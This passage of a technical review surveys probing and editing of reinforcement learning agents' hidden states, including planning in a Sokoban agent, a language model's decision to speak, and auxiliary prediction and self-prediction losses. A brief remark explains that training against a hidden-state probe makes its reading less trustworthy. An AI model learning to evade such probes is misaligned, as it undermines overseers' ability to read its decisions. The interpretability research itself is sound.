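They then made the world model worse in three ways: they made it much smaller, randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displayed the agent up to one step from its true position. In sample predictions, the small model showed the agent pushing a box through a wall and left out the blue square. When actions were replaced, the simulated agent gradually faded, and when its displayed position was unreliable, it vanished.

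Action accuracy generally fell less for predictors that read the plans of MuZero and Thinker than for those that relied on simulating DRC and IMPALA. A planner can follow a plan even if it was based on a poor forecast of the board. A policy run in a faulty simulation, however, receives boards unlike any in its training and may act differently than it would in the real game. Neither method was consistently better at predicting events. Chung and colleagues applied the two methods to different agents, without simulating the explicit planners, and trained only one agent of each type for each faulty model, so some of the difference may come from the agents themselves.

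Simulation can forecast behavior accurately, but even a perfect simulation wouldn't explain how the agent chooses its moves or show whether DRC's hidden state contains a plan.

### An arrow on every square

Chung and Krueger returned to that question with other researchers in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025). They studied a DRC agent trained for 250 million steps, ten times as long as the one in the earlier study. The agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

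They guessed that an agent with a grid-shaped memory would store its plan square by square, and probed for two properties of each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it will not do so again.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each episode and then labeled every earlier step. Raiman and colleagues rejected this method for OpenAI Five.

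The smallest probe was linear and read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. With five possible answers, it had 160 weights. A baseline probe received the raw observation of that square, which shows only whether the square contains a wall, a box, a target, the agent or some combination of these. A second pair of probes read a 3 × 3 patch of squares.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any route. The single-square baseline for box pushes had an F1 score of 0.96 on "never" and zero on three of the four directions. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five labels with equal weight. The table shows these averages, calculated from the scores they report for each label.

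| What the probe predicts | Input | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction | one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

This is strong evidence that the agent's future route is decodable. A linear probe with 160 weights and input from one square can't work out how to solve the level, so the agent must have worked out most of the solution. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probe's outputs usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a few mistakes. Mistakes are more common in the agent's path than in the boxes' paths.

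The comparison with the raw board is less decisive than the gap makes it look, because a square's raw description contains nothing about the rest of the level, whereas the agent's 32 numbers for that square already combine information from the whole board. The comparison therefore shows that the agent has processed the board, but not how well a large network could predict the route from the board alone. Chung and colleagues use a fairer baseline for that question, a trained nonlinear network that reads the whole board. The DRC agent's hidden state improved only moderately on that baseline, although the prediction targets differed between the two studies.

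The difference in targets may explain part of this. Bush and colleagues also trained linear probes on a layer's entire memory to predict which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. Despite having 10,240 weights, these probes only slightly outperformed a baseline that read the board. The agent seems to store where it will go and in which directions it will push the boxes, but not an ordered list of moves. If the agent plans several routes, the arrows don't indicate which one comes first. That would make it hard to extract an exact sequence of five actions, or to tell whether the agent will reach a blue square within five steps or much later.

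### Extra ticks and longer corridors

To see how the decoded plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks before its first move. The probes' macro F1 rose over these ticks in all three layers. The labels came from the agent's later behavior, so the plan in the hidden state gradually came to match what the agent would do.

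A hidden state might predict an action better simply because the action is closer in time, so the researchers also tested whether the additional ticks improved the agent's decisions. They built levels in which the agent starts beside a box that it can immediately push onto a target at the mouth of a corridor. The corridor contains another box and target, so this push earns a point but makes the level unsolvable by blocking the way in. To solve the level, the agent has to push the first box out of the way instead.

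If the agent plans by extending a path back from the end of the corridor, it should need more time for longer corridors, and it did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In examples with the longest corridor, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the arrow for the agent's first move changed once the path reached the entrance.

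In other examples, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, which Bush and colleagues compare to a parallel bidirectional search. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way, then changed to a longer route that worked. The researchers take such corrections as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five examples shown, but when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in only three of five. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

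These examples come from levels the researchers designed by hand, so they show that such revisions happen but not how often. The corridor experiment is better evidence of search because it measures success over 80 levels of each length.

The researchers also probed the agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The two kinds of arrow became decodable about when the agent began to solve more levels if given extra ticks. This fits with the agent using the arrows to plan, but both changes could have happened together without one depending on the other.

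### Writing a different plan into the hidden state

The test of whether the policy uses the arrows is to change them. For each answer *k*, a linear probe has a vector *w* of 32 weights, and it scores that answer by multiplying *w* with the numbers *g* that the agent stores for the square. To write an arrow into the hidden state, Bush and colleagues added the arrow's weight vector to those numbers:

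$$g' = g + w_k, \qquad w_k^{\top} g' = w_k^{\top} g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The second equation shows that the edit always raises the probe's score for the chosen answer. A changed reading at that square is therefore not evidence that the agent uses the decoded plan, so the evidence has to come from the agent's behavior. The edit changes only the hidden state during play, not the policy's parameters.

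The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push one box along either a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections gave 200 levels of each type. Left alone, the agent took the short option. During each episode, the researchers

1. added the "never" vector to the squares along the short route at every step, and
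2. added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto it or pushed the box off it.

An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five sets of vectors.

| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
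|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe's vectors worked better than random vectors in every case, which is good evidence that the policy uses the information they encode. The strongest result for boxes is in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked. The difference is smaller in the first layer. The random vectors' success rates also varied, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points for the agent's path, so some of them diverted the agent quite often.

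The edit marked only one square of the long route, but in the examples shown, the decoded arrows then filled in the rest. A change to the agent's next move alone would not explain this, so the agent appears to have built a new plan around the edit.

When Bush and colleagues left the "never" vectors out of the edit, it succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's own path than for the box's route. Much of the first result may therefore come from making the short path unattractive, as an imaginary wall would. That still requires the policy to use the encoded information, but it is a weaker form of control than giving the agent a new route. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong edits succeeded less often than moderate ones, probably because they produced hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

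The earlier edits had made the agent take a worse route, so the researchers also tried to improve its play on 200 levels where the first push could block a corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without extra ticks of waiting time. The researchers added an arrow for the agent's step into the corridor, an arrow for pushing the first box aside, or both. Some of these edits enabled the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed, much as extra ticks did. The researchers again compared the arrows with random vectors, which helped to separate the arrows' effect from that of merely disturbing the agent.

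### The best layer to read may not be the best to edit

The corridor levels also show that the agent does not necessarily use information that a probe can decode accurately. Box directions were easiest to decode from the second layer, with a macro F1 of 0.93 for the single-square probe. Yet in the corridor levels, writing a box direction into that layer worked no better than adding a random vector, while writing the agent's own direction there was highly successful. In the third layer, writing box directions worked much better than writing agent directions. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its plans in or just after the second layer and revises the box routes in the third.

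Edits to the second layer still steered boxes successfully 72.7% of the time in the levels with two box routes. Whether the policy uses a piece of information can therefore depend on the layer and the situation.

The researchers found similar mismatches in other agents. One had nine recurrent layers and ran only one tick per move. Its box routes were somewhat easier to decode from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but edits to the sixth were much more successful. In an agent without recurrence, built from 24 convolutional blocks, edits to the first block worked very well, even though probes on later blocks were more accurate. A later layer may contain a clear record of a plan after the agent has finished the computation that could change it. A probe on that layer would help forecast the agent's behavior but would be less useful for finding out what causes it.

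The probes and interventions are good evidence that this agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences is weaker, because it relies largely on selected examples. Sokoban also makes plans easier to find, because both the board and the agent's memory are grids and the researchers could guess what a plan would look like. They found preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man, another grid game, but left open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in other kinds of environment.

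### A language model that decides whether to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) applied probes to a simpler choice, in which a language model reads part of a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can give its decision immediately or write out its reasoning first. They asked whether the decision is already in the hidden state before the reasoning begins.

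Three features of the data could give a misleading answer:

- **Class imbalance.** Speaking is right in only about 13% of cases, so a probe that always predicts silence is about 87% accurate without decoding anything. The distortion can also go the other way, and Mendi and Bent warn that raw accuracy can understate what the activations contain. They used AUROC instead, which measures how well a probe ranks the speaking cases above the silent ones (0.5 is chance).
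- **Mixed test sets.** The speaking cases came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could separate the two by recognizing the kind of text. When the researchers tested within a single type of scenario, decodability before reasoning fell close to what the text alone allowed.
- **Clues in the wording.** Even within a type of scenario, some conversations contain words that make speaking more likely to be right. A simple classifier that saw only the words reached an AUROC of 0.631.

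With these controls, probes on the hidden state before reasoning scored 0.664, barely above the text-only classifier. Their score stayed at 0.64–0.68 until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 by the end. When the model was fine-tuned to decide immediately, probes at the prompt position decoded its decision at 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. The reasoning model's low initial score is therefore unlikely to mean that such probes can't find decisions.

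The result before reasoning depends on the type of input. It comes from reconstructed three-line conversations. In full conversations, a modest signal remained beyond the text-only baseline. Probes trained on the short conversations performed near chance on the full ones, so the researchers had to train new probes.

The high score after reasoning also needs careful interpretation, because by then the model has written text that may reveal its decision. The text-only classifier saw the original conversation but not this reasoning. Mendi and Bent found signs of such a leak when they probed for the model's reason for speaking, such as correcting an error or supplying data. In cases where the model's stated reason differed from the correct one, the base model's probe matched the stated reason 25.8% of the time before the reasoning and 40.4% at the end of it. Its matches with the correct reason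 fell from 34.8% to 20.2%. A classifier that read the reasoning would be a better baseline for the decision probes applied after reasoning, too.

The researchers also trained the reasoning model by reinforcement learning, using one reward for correct decisions and another that added a bonus when completing the reasoning changed the decision. Probes on the original model and both trained versions scored close to probes trained on shuffled labels before the reasoning, and their scores rose in the same way after it. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the training hardly changed decision quality. Macro F1 was 0.536 for the original model and 0.520 and 0.500 for the two trained versions probed.

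Mendi and Bent did not use the probes in either reward, because a reading of an agent's hidden state generally becomes less trustworthy once the agent is trained against that reading.

They tested use by changing the written reasoning, whereas Bush and colleagues edited the hidden state. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is evidence that the first half of the reasoning had some influence on the decision. They did not test whether the model uses the particular activations that the probes read.

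## Agents whose hidden state is trained by predictions alone

Zheng and colleagues used prediction heads to form the agent's hidden state, whereas the probes in the Sokoban and conversation studies read hidden states that other losses had already formed. They kept the policy loss from training the trunk, so the reward trained only the policy and value heads. If such an agent plays well, training on predictions must have produced features that a policy can use.

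Zheng and colleagues also chose the predictions at random. Mirowski and colleagues had picked depth and loop closure because they expected those tasks to help with navigation. Zheng and colleagues suspected that many arbitrary predictions would work as well if they reached several steps ahead and depended on the agent's actions.

### The question network and the answer network

The question network is a graph that defines the prediction targets. The program generates it at random before training and keeps it fixed. Each feature node is a number computed from two successive observations. Each prediction node has arrows to whatever it predicts, which can be the next value of a feature, the next value of another prediction, or a sum of the two. A prediction node can also have an action attached, and it then predicts only what happens if the agent takes that action now. The answer network is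 the prediction head, with one output for every prediction node.

For a prediction *i* that carries the action *a*ⁱ, the target is

$$y_t^i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k W_{ik}\, f_{t+1}^k + \sum_j W_{ij}\, y_{t+1}^j \;\Big|\; A_t = a^i\Big]$$

The *f*'s are features, the *y*'s on the right are other predictions, and *W* holds the weights of the arrows, with zero where there is no arrow. A prediction without an action omits the condition and applies when the agent follows its policy. In training, the answer network's own later outputs replace the *y*'s, so the labels are bootstrapped, like those of OpenAI Five's heads.

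For Atari games, Zheng and colleagues divided the 84 × 84 screen into 16 square patches and applied the same random linear function *g* to each. The feature is how much *g* changes from one frame to the next. Suppose *g* is 2.0, 2.5 and 1.5 for one patch in three successive frames, and the agent moves left and then right. Node 1 carries the action "right" and predicts the next value of the feature. Node 2 carries the action "left" and has arrows to the feature and to node 1, both with weight 1.

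1. The feature is |2.5 − 2.0| = 0.5 after the first move and |1.5 − 2.5| = 1.0 after the second.
2. Node 1's target before the second move is therefore 1.0.
3. Node 2's target before the first move is the feature's next value plus node 1's prediction one step later. If the answer network gives 0.8 for node 1 at that point, the target is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.
4. Once node 1's output has reached 1.0, node 2's target is 1.5, the total change in the patch over two steps if the agent moves left and then right.

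If the agent had moved right first, node 2 would have learned nothing from that step. But the second move does not have to be "right" for node 2 to learn, because node 1's output supplies that part of the target. The answer network can therefore learn about a long sequence of actions that the agent has never carried out in full.

The random generator builds such graphs in layers. The first layer has one node per feature, which predicts the feature's discounted sum through an arrow back to itself with weight 0.95. In the Atari experiments, eight more layers followed, each with 16 nodes per action. Each of those nodes has one arrow to a random node in the previous layer and one to a random feature. This gives 528 predictions for a game with four actions and 2,320 for a game with 18.

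### Telling 49 cells apart

To see what depth contributes, Zheng and colleagues used an empty 7 × 7 grid with a reward at one cell in the top row. The agent moved at random, and the value head had to learn the expected future reward from each cell. A stop-gradient separated the value head from the trunk. The only feature was "touch", which was 1 when a wall blocked the agent's move and 0 otherwise.

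A trunk trained to predict the discounted sum of touches did about as poorly as an untrained one. Under random movement, cells that mirror each other have the same expected number of touches, but their distances from the reward differ. The researchers then tried a full tree of predictions, which covers every sequence of actions up to a given depth. A tree one step deep did much better, and a tree three steps deep matched a network trained end to end on the reward.

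Counting wall contacts shows why three steps are enough. An agent that tries to move left three times touches the wall three times from the first column, twice from the second, once from the third, and never from the others. Moving right gives the same counts from the other side, so the two counts together identify all seven columns. Moving up and down identifies the rows in the same way. One-step predictions distinguish only 3 × 3 = 9 groups of cells, which matches the pattern in the learned values. Two steps distinguish 25 groups, and three steps distinguish all 49 cells.

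Full trees soon become too large because each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by four. Random graphs of depth four did as well as the full tree of that depth when they used the touch feature or 64 random features, but worse with a single random feature.

### Results on Atari and DeepMind Lab

Zheng and colleagues next compared kinds of questions on six Atari games, still blocking the policy loss from the trunk. The table compares each simpler kind with the random graphs described above.

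| Questions | Result relative to the random graphs |
|---|---|
| One step ahead, with actions | worse in all six games, and the worst of all four kinds |
| Several steps ahead, without actions | consistently worse |
| Discounted sums of many more random features, without actions | worse in three games, about equal in two, better in one |

Depth and actions both matter, although a large enough set of simple discounted sums performs almost as well. On the game Breakout, the researchers also varied the discount, depth, number of features and number of nodes per action one at a time. Deeper predictions tended to give higher scores, and a range of values worked well for each setting.

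The main comparison covered 49 Atari games and 12 DeepMind Lab tasks, with five runs each. The base agent was A2C, a synchronous version of the method that trained the maze agents. The baseline auxiliary tasks were UNREAL's pixel control, value prediction with ten different discount factors, and CURL, a contrastive loss on images that was tested only on Atari.

In joint training, where both losses reached the trunk, random questions matched or clearly beat the rival tasks on Atari and clearly beat them on DeepMind Lab. CURL lowered A2C's performance in the long run, though it had helped in earlier work with much less data. When the policy loss was kept from reaching the trunk, the agent with random questions still beat ordinary A2C on Atari, which none of the rival tasks did, and matched A2C's final performance on DeepMind Lab. DeepMind Lab was the harder test because the trunk there included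 a recurrent layer, so the predictions had to train the agent's memory as well as its vision.

These results show that questions nobody designed for the game can produce a usable hidden state, and the answer network slowed training by only 6%. However, A2C was a modest baseline even in 2021, so the strongest agents may still need reward gradients to shape their hidden state.

### What blocking the policy loss isolates

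An auxiliary prediction head can raise an agent's score for reasons other than the features it adds to the hidden state. For example, its gradient might change how fast the trunk learns from reward. Preventing the policy loss from training the trunk rules this out.

The reward still influences the trunk indirectly, because it trains the policy, and the policy determines what the agent sees. As the agent improves at a game, it reaches new situations, and the trunk trains on those. The policy also affects the targets of every prediction that isn't conditioned on an action. A stricter experiment would keep the data fixed, as Guo and colleagues did when they trained on random movement. The reward also trained a separate layer of 512 units in the policy, so the information in the hidden state didn't need to be in a form ready for choosing actions.

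The blocked setting also cannot show what the predictions do in ordinary joint training. Training on reward might produce many of the same features without the predictions, or the two gradients might conflict. An auxiliary task too narrow to train a trunk alone may still be valuable if it trains features that the reward does not. The rival tasks' failure to beat A2C in the blocked setting is therefore not evidence that they are useless as additions to reward training.

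Random questions are also of little use for inspecting an agent. A person can interpret a position decoder's output, but few people would learn much from a correct forecast of how a random sum of pixels will change over eight moves.

### How prediction arranges the states

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, directly examined how prediction arranges states. Their heads were attached, so the trunk also learned from reward, through Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The agent had to find a hidden reward in an 8 × 8 grid from a picture of its own location, which the trunk compressed into a few numbers, sometimes ten or fewer. In the main experiments, all the agents learned from random movement, so differences between their hidden states can't come from having visited different parts of the grid.

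The prediction head takes the hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state. A second loss, called negative sampling, pushes apart the hidden states of randomly chosen moments. Fang and Stachenfeld plotted the hidden states in three dimensions for three versions of the agent:

| Extra loss | Layout of the grid's cells in the hidden state |
|---|---|
| None | stretched out around the reward |
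| Negative sampling only | evenly spaced, regardless of which cells are connected |
| Negative sampling and prediction | close to the overall shape of the grid |

Each layout fits the loss that produced it. Q-learning needs fine distinctions mainly near the reward, where values change. Negative sampling treats adjacent and distant cells alike. A small head can predict most easily if each action shifts the hidden state in a regular way, as a step shifts a position on a map.

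Without an extra loss, the agent was more prone to representation collapse, in which a network gives different situations nearly the same hidden state. More of its units stayed inactive throughout the task, and its hidden states for different cells remained more alike. All three versions learned the task when the hidden state was large enough, but the version with prediction learned fastest. It also performed best when the hidden state was very small. Negative sampling alone lacked this advantage even though it also kept the hidden states distinct, so the benefit of prediction seems to come partly from the map-like arrangement. The advantage disappeared as the researchers made the outcomes of actions more random.

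To test the effect of the prediction horizon, they froze the trunk after training, moved the reward, and retrained only the value network. Agents trained on longer-range predictions learned the new task faster, especially with larger hidden states, although any horizon beyond one step seemed to be enough. Longer horizons also placed opposite corners of the grid further apart, while short ones produced curved maps that were accurate only locally.

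Such a map can hinder learning when the environment changes. When the researchers kept the reward in place but scrambled the connections between cells, agents with prediction relearned the task less well than those with negative sampling alone. The gap was larger when the original training had used less random movement, which suggests that the hidden state had encoded the old policy's behavior as well as the old layout.

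The comparison with the brain is based on the many units in the prediction head that responded to particular places, as cells in the hippocampus do. Far fewer units did so without the prediction loss. Fang and Stachenfeld propose that the hippocampus may help other regions form useful representations even when the animal isn't planning.

### When self-prediction collapses

Negative sampling was there for a reason. When the target of a prediction is the agent's own next hidden state, the loss is

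$$\big\lVert P(\phi(x_t)) - \mathrm{sg}(\phi(x_{t+1})) \big\rVert^2$$

where φ is the trunk, *P* the prediction head and sg the stop-gradient. A trunk that outputs the same vector for every observation makes this loss zero and retains no information. Random questions don't have this weakness, because their features come from the screen.

Some agents use self-prediction without negative samples. An early example is *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which added self-prediction to a value-learning agent and took the targets from a slowly updated copy of the trunk. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) identified two conditions that prevent collapse in a simplified, linear version. The stop-gradient must be on the target, and the prediction head must be optimal for the current hidden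 states before each trunk update.

The reason lies in how least squares works. The errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with the features it uses. The trunk's gradient consists of those errors, so it moves the features at right angles to the ones already present. With Φ as the matrix that lists every state's features, and a dot for the rate of change,

$$\Phi^{\top}\dot{\Phi} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Phi^{\top}\Phi \ \text{stays constant}$$

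The features can rotate, but they can't shrink to zero or merge. When Tang and colleagues removed either condition in simulations, the features began to align. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, and Tang and colleagues still saw partial collapse with realistic step sizes.

The features rotate towards those that best predict themselves. These are the top eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. An eigenvector assigns every state a number *v* whose expected next value is a fixed multiple of its current one:

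$$\mathbb{E}[v(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] = \lambda\, v(x_t)$$

The further λ is from zero, the more predictable the feature. In a grid, features with λ close to 1 tend to vary smoothly from place to place, which may help explain the map-like layouts. The result requires every transition to be as likely as its reverse, and even then training can fail to reach the best features. In a three-state example without this symmetry, the features barely improved.

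In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) found a related risk in value prediction. If an agent has many value heads but receives no reward, its features turn towards the same eigenvectors while shrinking towards zero. Giving each head its own random reward prevents the shrinkage. Those heads closely resemble the first layer of a random question network, and they generally helped in Atari games with rare rewards. The theory assumes infinitely many heads with fixed weights, and the features developed differently when Lyle and Rowland trained the weights too.

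Theory also suggests why actions mattered in the Atari comparison. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that self-prediction without actions ranks features by the square of their average λ, whereas self-prediction with actions ranks them by the average square:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_a^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_a]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\lambda_a)$$

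For example, a lamp might usually stay as it is if the agent waits (λ = 0.9) and usually switch if the agent presses a button (λ = −0.9). If the agent does each half the time, the average λ is 0, so knowing the lamp's present state doesn't help a predictor that isn't given the action. When the predictor is given the action, the score is 0.81. Khetarpal and colleagues call their assumptions strong and impractical, but the version with actions also did better overall in their experiments with deep networks.

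### Self-prediction in 2025 and 2026

*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) supports the earlier finding about horizons. The inputs don't show which states are neighbors, and networks arrange their activations like the underlying states only if they predict far enough ahead. The required horizon grows in proportion to the number of states, so a horizon long enough for a small grid may be much too short for a large environment.

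*TD-JEPA* (2025) pretrains on recorded data without rewards, learning long-range self-predictions together with a set of policies. It can then optimize a new reward function without further training. It matched or beat the leading methods on 13 datasets of movement, navigation and object handling. These results are stronger evidence that prediction can produce a general-purpose hidden state than results from agents with a blocked gradient, because no reward influenced the pretraining.

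In ordinary reinforcement learning, the benefit is less reliable. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that it helps when the reward carries little information. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) places an extra layer between the shared representation and the self-prediction target, so that the loss constrains the representation less. It also adds a head that predicts the next observation, which would be impossible from a constant hidden state.

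In *R2R2*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reuse their data heavily, with 20 updates for every step in the environment. The prediction losses train the trunk, and the policy and value networks learn from its output. A penalty on redundant features improved one such agent, TD7, by about 22%. The penalty leaves out the usual step of subtracting each feature's average, because Song and colleagues argue that this would remove the top eigenvector. But that eigenvector has the same value in every state, so it can't help tell states apart, and they acknowledge that the network could in theory restore it. The measured improvement supports the method better than this argument does. When they added self-prediction to another agent, they also gave its policy the original state directly in case the trunk lost details, so that policy did not depend on predictions alone.

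Hidden states can also still collapse in practice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) examines models that predict future hidden states so that a planner can choose actions. Removing the term that prevents collapse cut the prediction error by a factor of more than 10,000, to about two millionths. Planning success on four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 episodes, but the drop on the first task is too large to be chance. A very low self-prediction loss can therefore mean that the hidden state is easy to predict because it contains almost no information.

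## Two tasks with a known hidden state: an automaton and a card game

The prediction loss is a poor measure of how a head has changed the trunk, as collapsed hidden states show. A better measure compares the agent's hidden state with the true state of the task, which the experimenter must therefore know at every step. Two projects from 2026 use tasks that meet this condition. In one, a small automaton generates a stream of symbols. The other uses a card game in which the dealing program keeps a record of what the face-down cards are.

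### Steering an automaton half the time

An automaton is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol being read. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) turned such automata into control tasks. The simplest is parity, which has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so an automaton that starts in even and reads 1, 0, 1, 1 moves through odd, odd, even and odd.

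The agent sees every symbol and the time remaining, but never the automaton's state. On about half of the steps, picked at random, it chooses the next symbol, and on the others the environment inserts a random one. The agent earns 1 point if the automaton ends in an accepting state, such as "even", and 0 otherwise. The symbols it has seen fully determine the automaton's state, so it only has to keep count and, unlike a maze agent with a belief state, doesn't have to guess.

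Since Allchin knows the automaton, he can compute the best achievable chance of success by working backwards from the end:

$$V(q, r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\, r-1) + (1-c)\,\operatorname{mean}_a V(\delta(q,a),\, r-1)$$

Here *q* is the state, *r* the number of steps left, δ(*q*, *a*) the state reached from *q* after symbol *a*, and *c* the probability that the agent is in control. With no steps left, *V* is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. For parity, an agent that has kept count always succeeds if it controls the last step and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, so with *c* = 0.5 the optimum is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Allchin divides every reward by the optimum. A random player ends on an even count half the time, so it scores 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67.

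Most of the other tasks discussed here are counters, which read the symbols as a binary number and keep its remainder after division by *k*. Appending a digit *a* doubles the number and adds *a*, so the remainder goes from *q* to (2*q* + *a*) mod *k*. With *k* = 5, the stream 1, 0, 1 takes the remainder from 0 to 1, then 2, then back to 0. Random play on this counter scores about 0.37.

### The probe gap

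The main agent has a GRU, a recurrent layer similar to an LSTM, and is trained with PPO. After training, Allchin runs the agent and fits a linear probe to predict the task's true state from the GRU's hidden state. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy on held-out episodes minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

If an agent spent equal time in all five states of the *k* = 5 counter, guessing would be right 20% of the time and a perfect probe would have a gap of 0.80. But a skilled agent keeps the automaton near its accepting states, which makes guessing easier and lowers the maximum gap. A probe gap of 0.36 can therefore be close to the maximum for one task and well below it for another. Allchin uses the gap of an agent whose trunk also trains on the true state as a reference.

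He also trained the GRU directly on the true state, using random streams. It learned to count perfectly, even on streams four times as long as those in training. The network is therefore large enough for the task, so when a reinforcement learning agent has a low probe gap, the cause is probably what it learned.

### A head that predicts the true state

The reference agent has a head that predicts the automaton's state at every step. The experimenter supplies the head's labels, so it is a research tool and could not be used in an unfamiliar task. The table gives averages over five training runs for each counter. The last column is the change in normalised reward when the head is added.

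| *k* | Reward without the head | Probe gap without the head | Gap as a share of the reference agent's | Change in reward with the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 83% | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 99% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 52% | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 61% | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55% | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 31% | +0.43 |

With *k* = 2, the remainder is just the last digit, and with *k* = 3, reward alone teaches the agent nearly everything the head would, so the head is redundant in both cases. From *k* = 5 upwards, much of the true state can't be decoded after training on reward alone, and adding the head greatly improves play. The larger probe gap is unsurprising, because the head trains the trunk on the same quantity that the probe is used to decode. The improvement in reward is more informative, because it means the policy could use what the trunk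 learned.

How redundant the head is also depends on the learning method. Allchin first used A2C, a weaker method, which left the probe gap near zero on both parity and the *k* = 3 counter. An experiment he had specified in advance then showed that a rare reward can teach an agent the state, contrary to a conclusion he had considered. With PPO, the gap rose to between 0.13 and 0.34, depending on the task and on how the method assigned credit to earlier actions. Training A2C for five times as long also solved the *k* = 3 counter, raising the reward from 0.51 to 0.95 and the gap from 0.02 to 0.34. A true-state head on this counter might therefore have looked essential when compared with a short A2C run but useless when compared with PPO.

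On parity, the longer A2C run stayed at a gap of 0.02 and a reward of 0.67, which is exactly what random play scores. The agent may therefore not have found a shortcut, although Allchin describes it as stuck on one that earns reward without the state.

His explanation for why reward teaches so little starts from how much the true state at time *t* still matters for the outcome:

$$\Delta_t = \max_{q,q'}\,\big|\,P(\text{accept} \mid q_t = q) - P(\text{accept} \mid q_t = q')\,\big|$$

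He shows that the contribution of step *t* to the policy gradient can't exceed Δ times the average size of the gradient of log π. In parity, one random symbol after step *t* makes even and odd equally likely, so Δ drops to zero. In the larger counters, Δ is 0.5 after one random symbol, 0.25 after two and about 0.03 after five. Only the last few decisions affect the reward much, but the agent has to keep count over the whole stream to make them correctly. The head avoids this problem because it has a correct answer to learn from at every step, even when that step has little effect on the reward.

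This analysis applies to automata in which no symbol merges two states, so that nothing in the stream can be forgotten. Allchin tested the pattern on 153 randomly generated automata. Among those that never merge states, more than four in five produced agents from which a linear probe recovered less than half of the achievable state information. Checking an automaton for this property before training gives some warning that a head might be needed. Automata without the property may also need one, because many agents trained on them failed to learn the state too.

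### A head that needs no labels

Allchin's second head predicts what the agent will observe next, so the data already contains its labels. In the basic task, this can't teach the agent the automaton's true state, because the next symbol is either random or the agent's own choice, and the state doesn't affect the random ones. He therefore added an observation channel that reveals a "colouring" of the state with probability β at each step. The next table shows the results for the *k* = 5 counter, with standard deviations across training runs.

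| State revealed | Prediction head | Runs | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | no | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |
| never (β = 0) | yes | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| on 10% of steps | no | 5 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| on 10% of steps | yes | 5 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |

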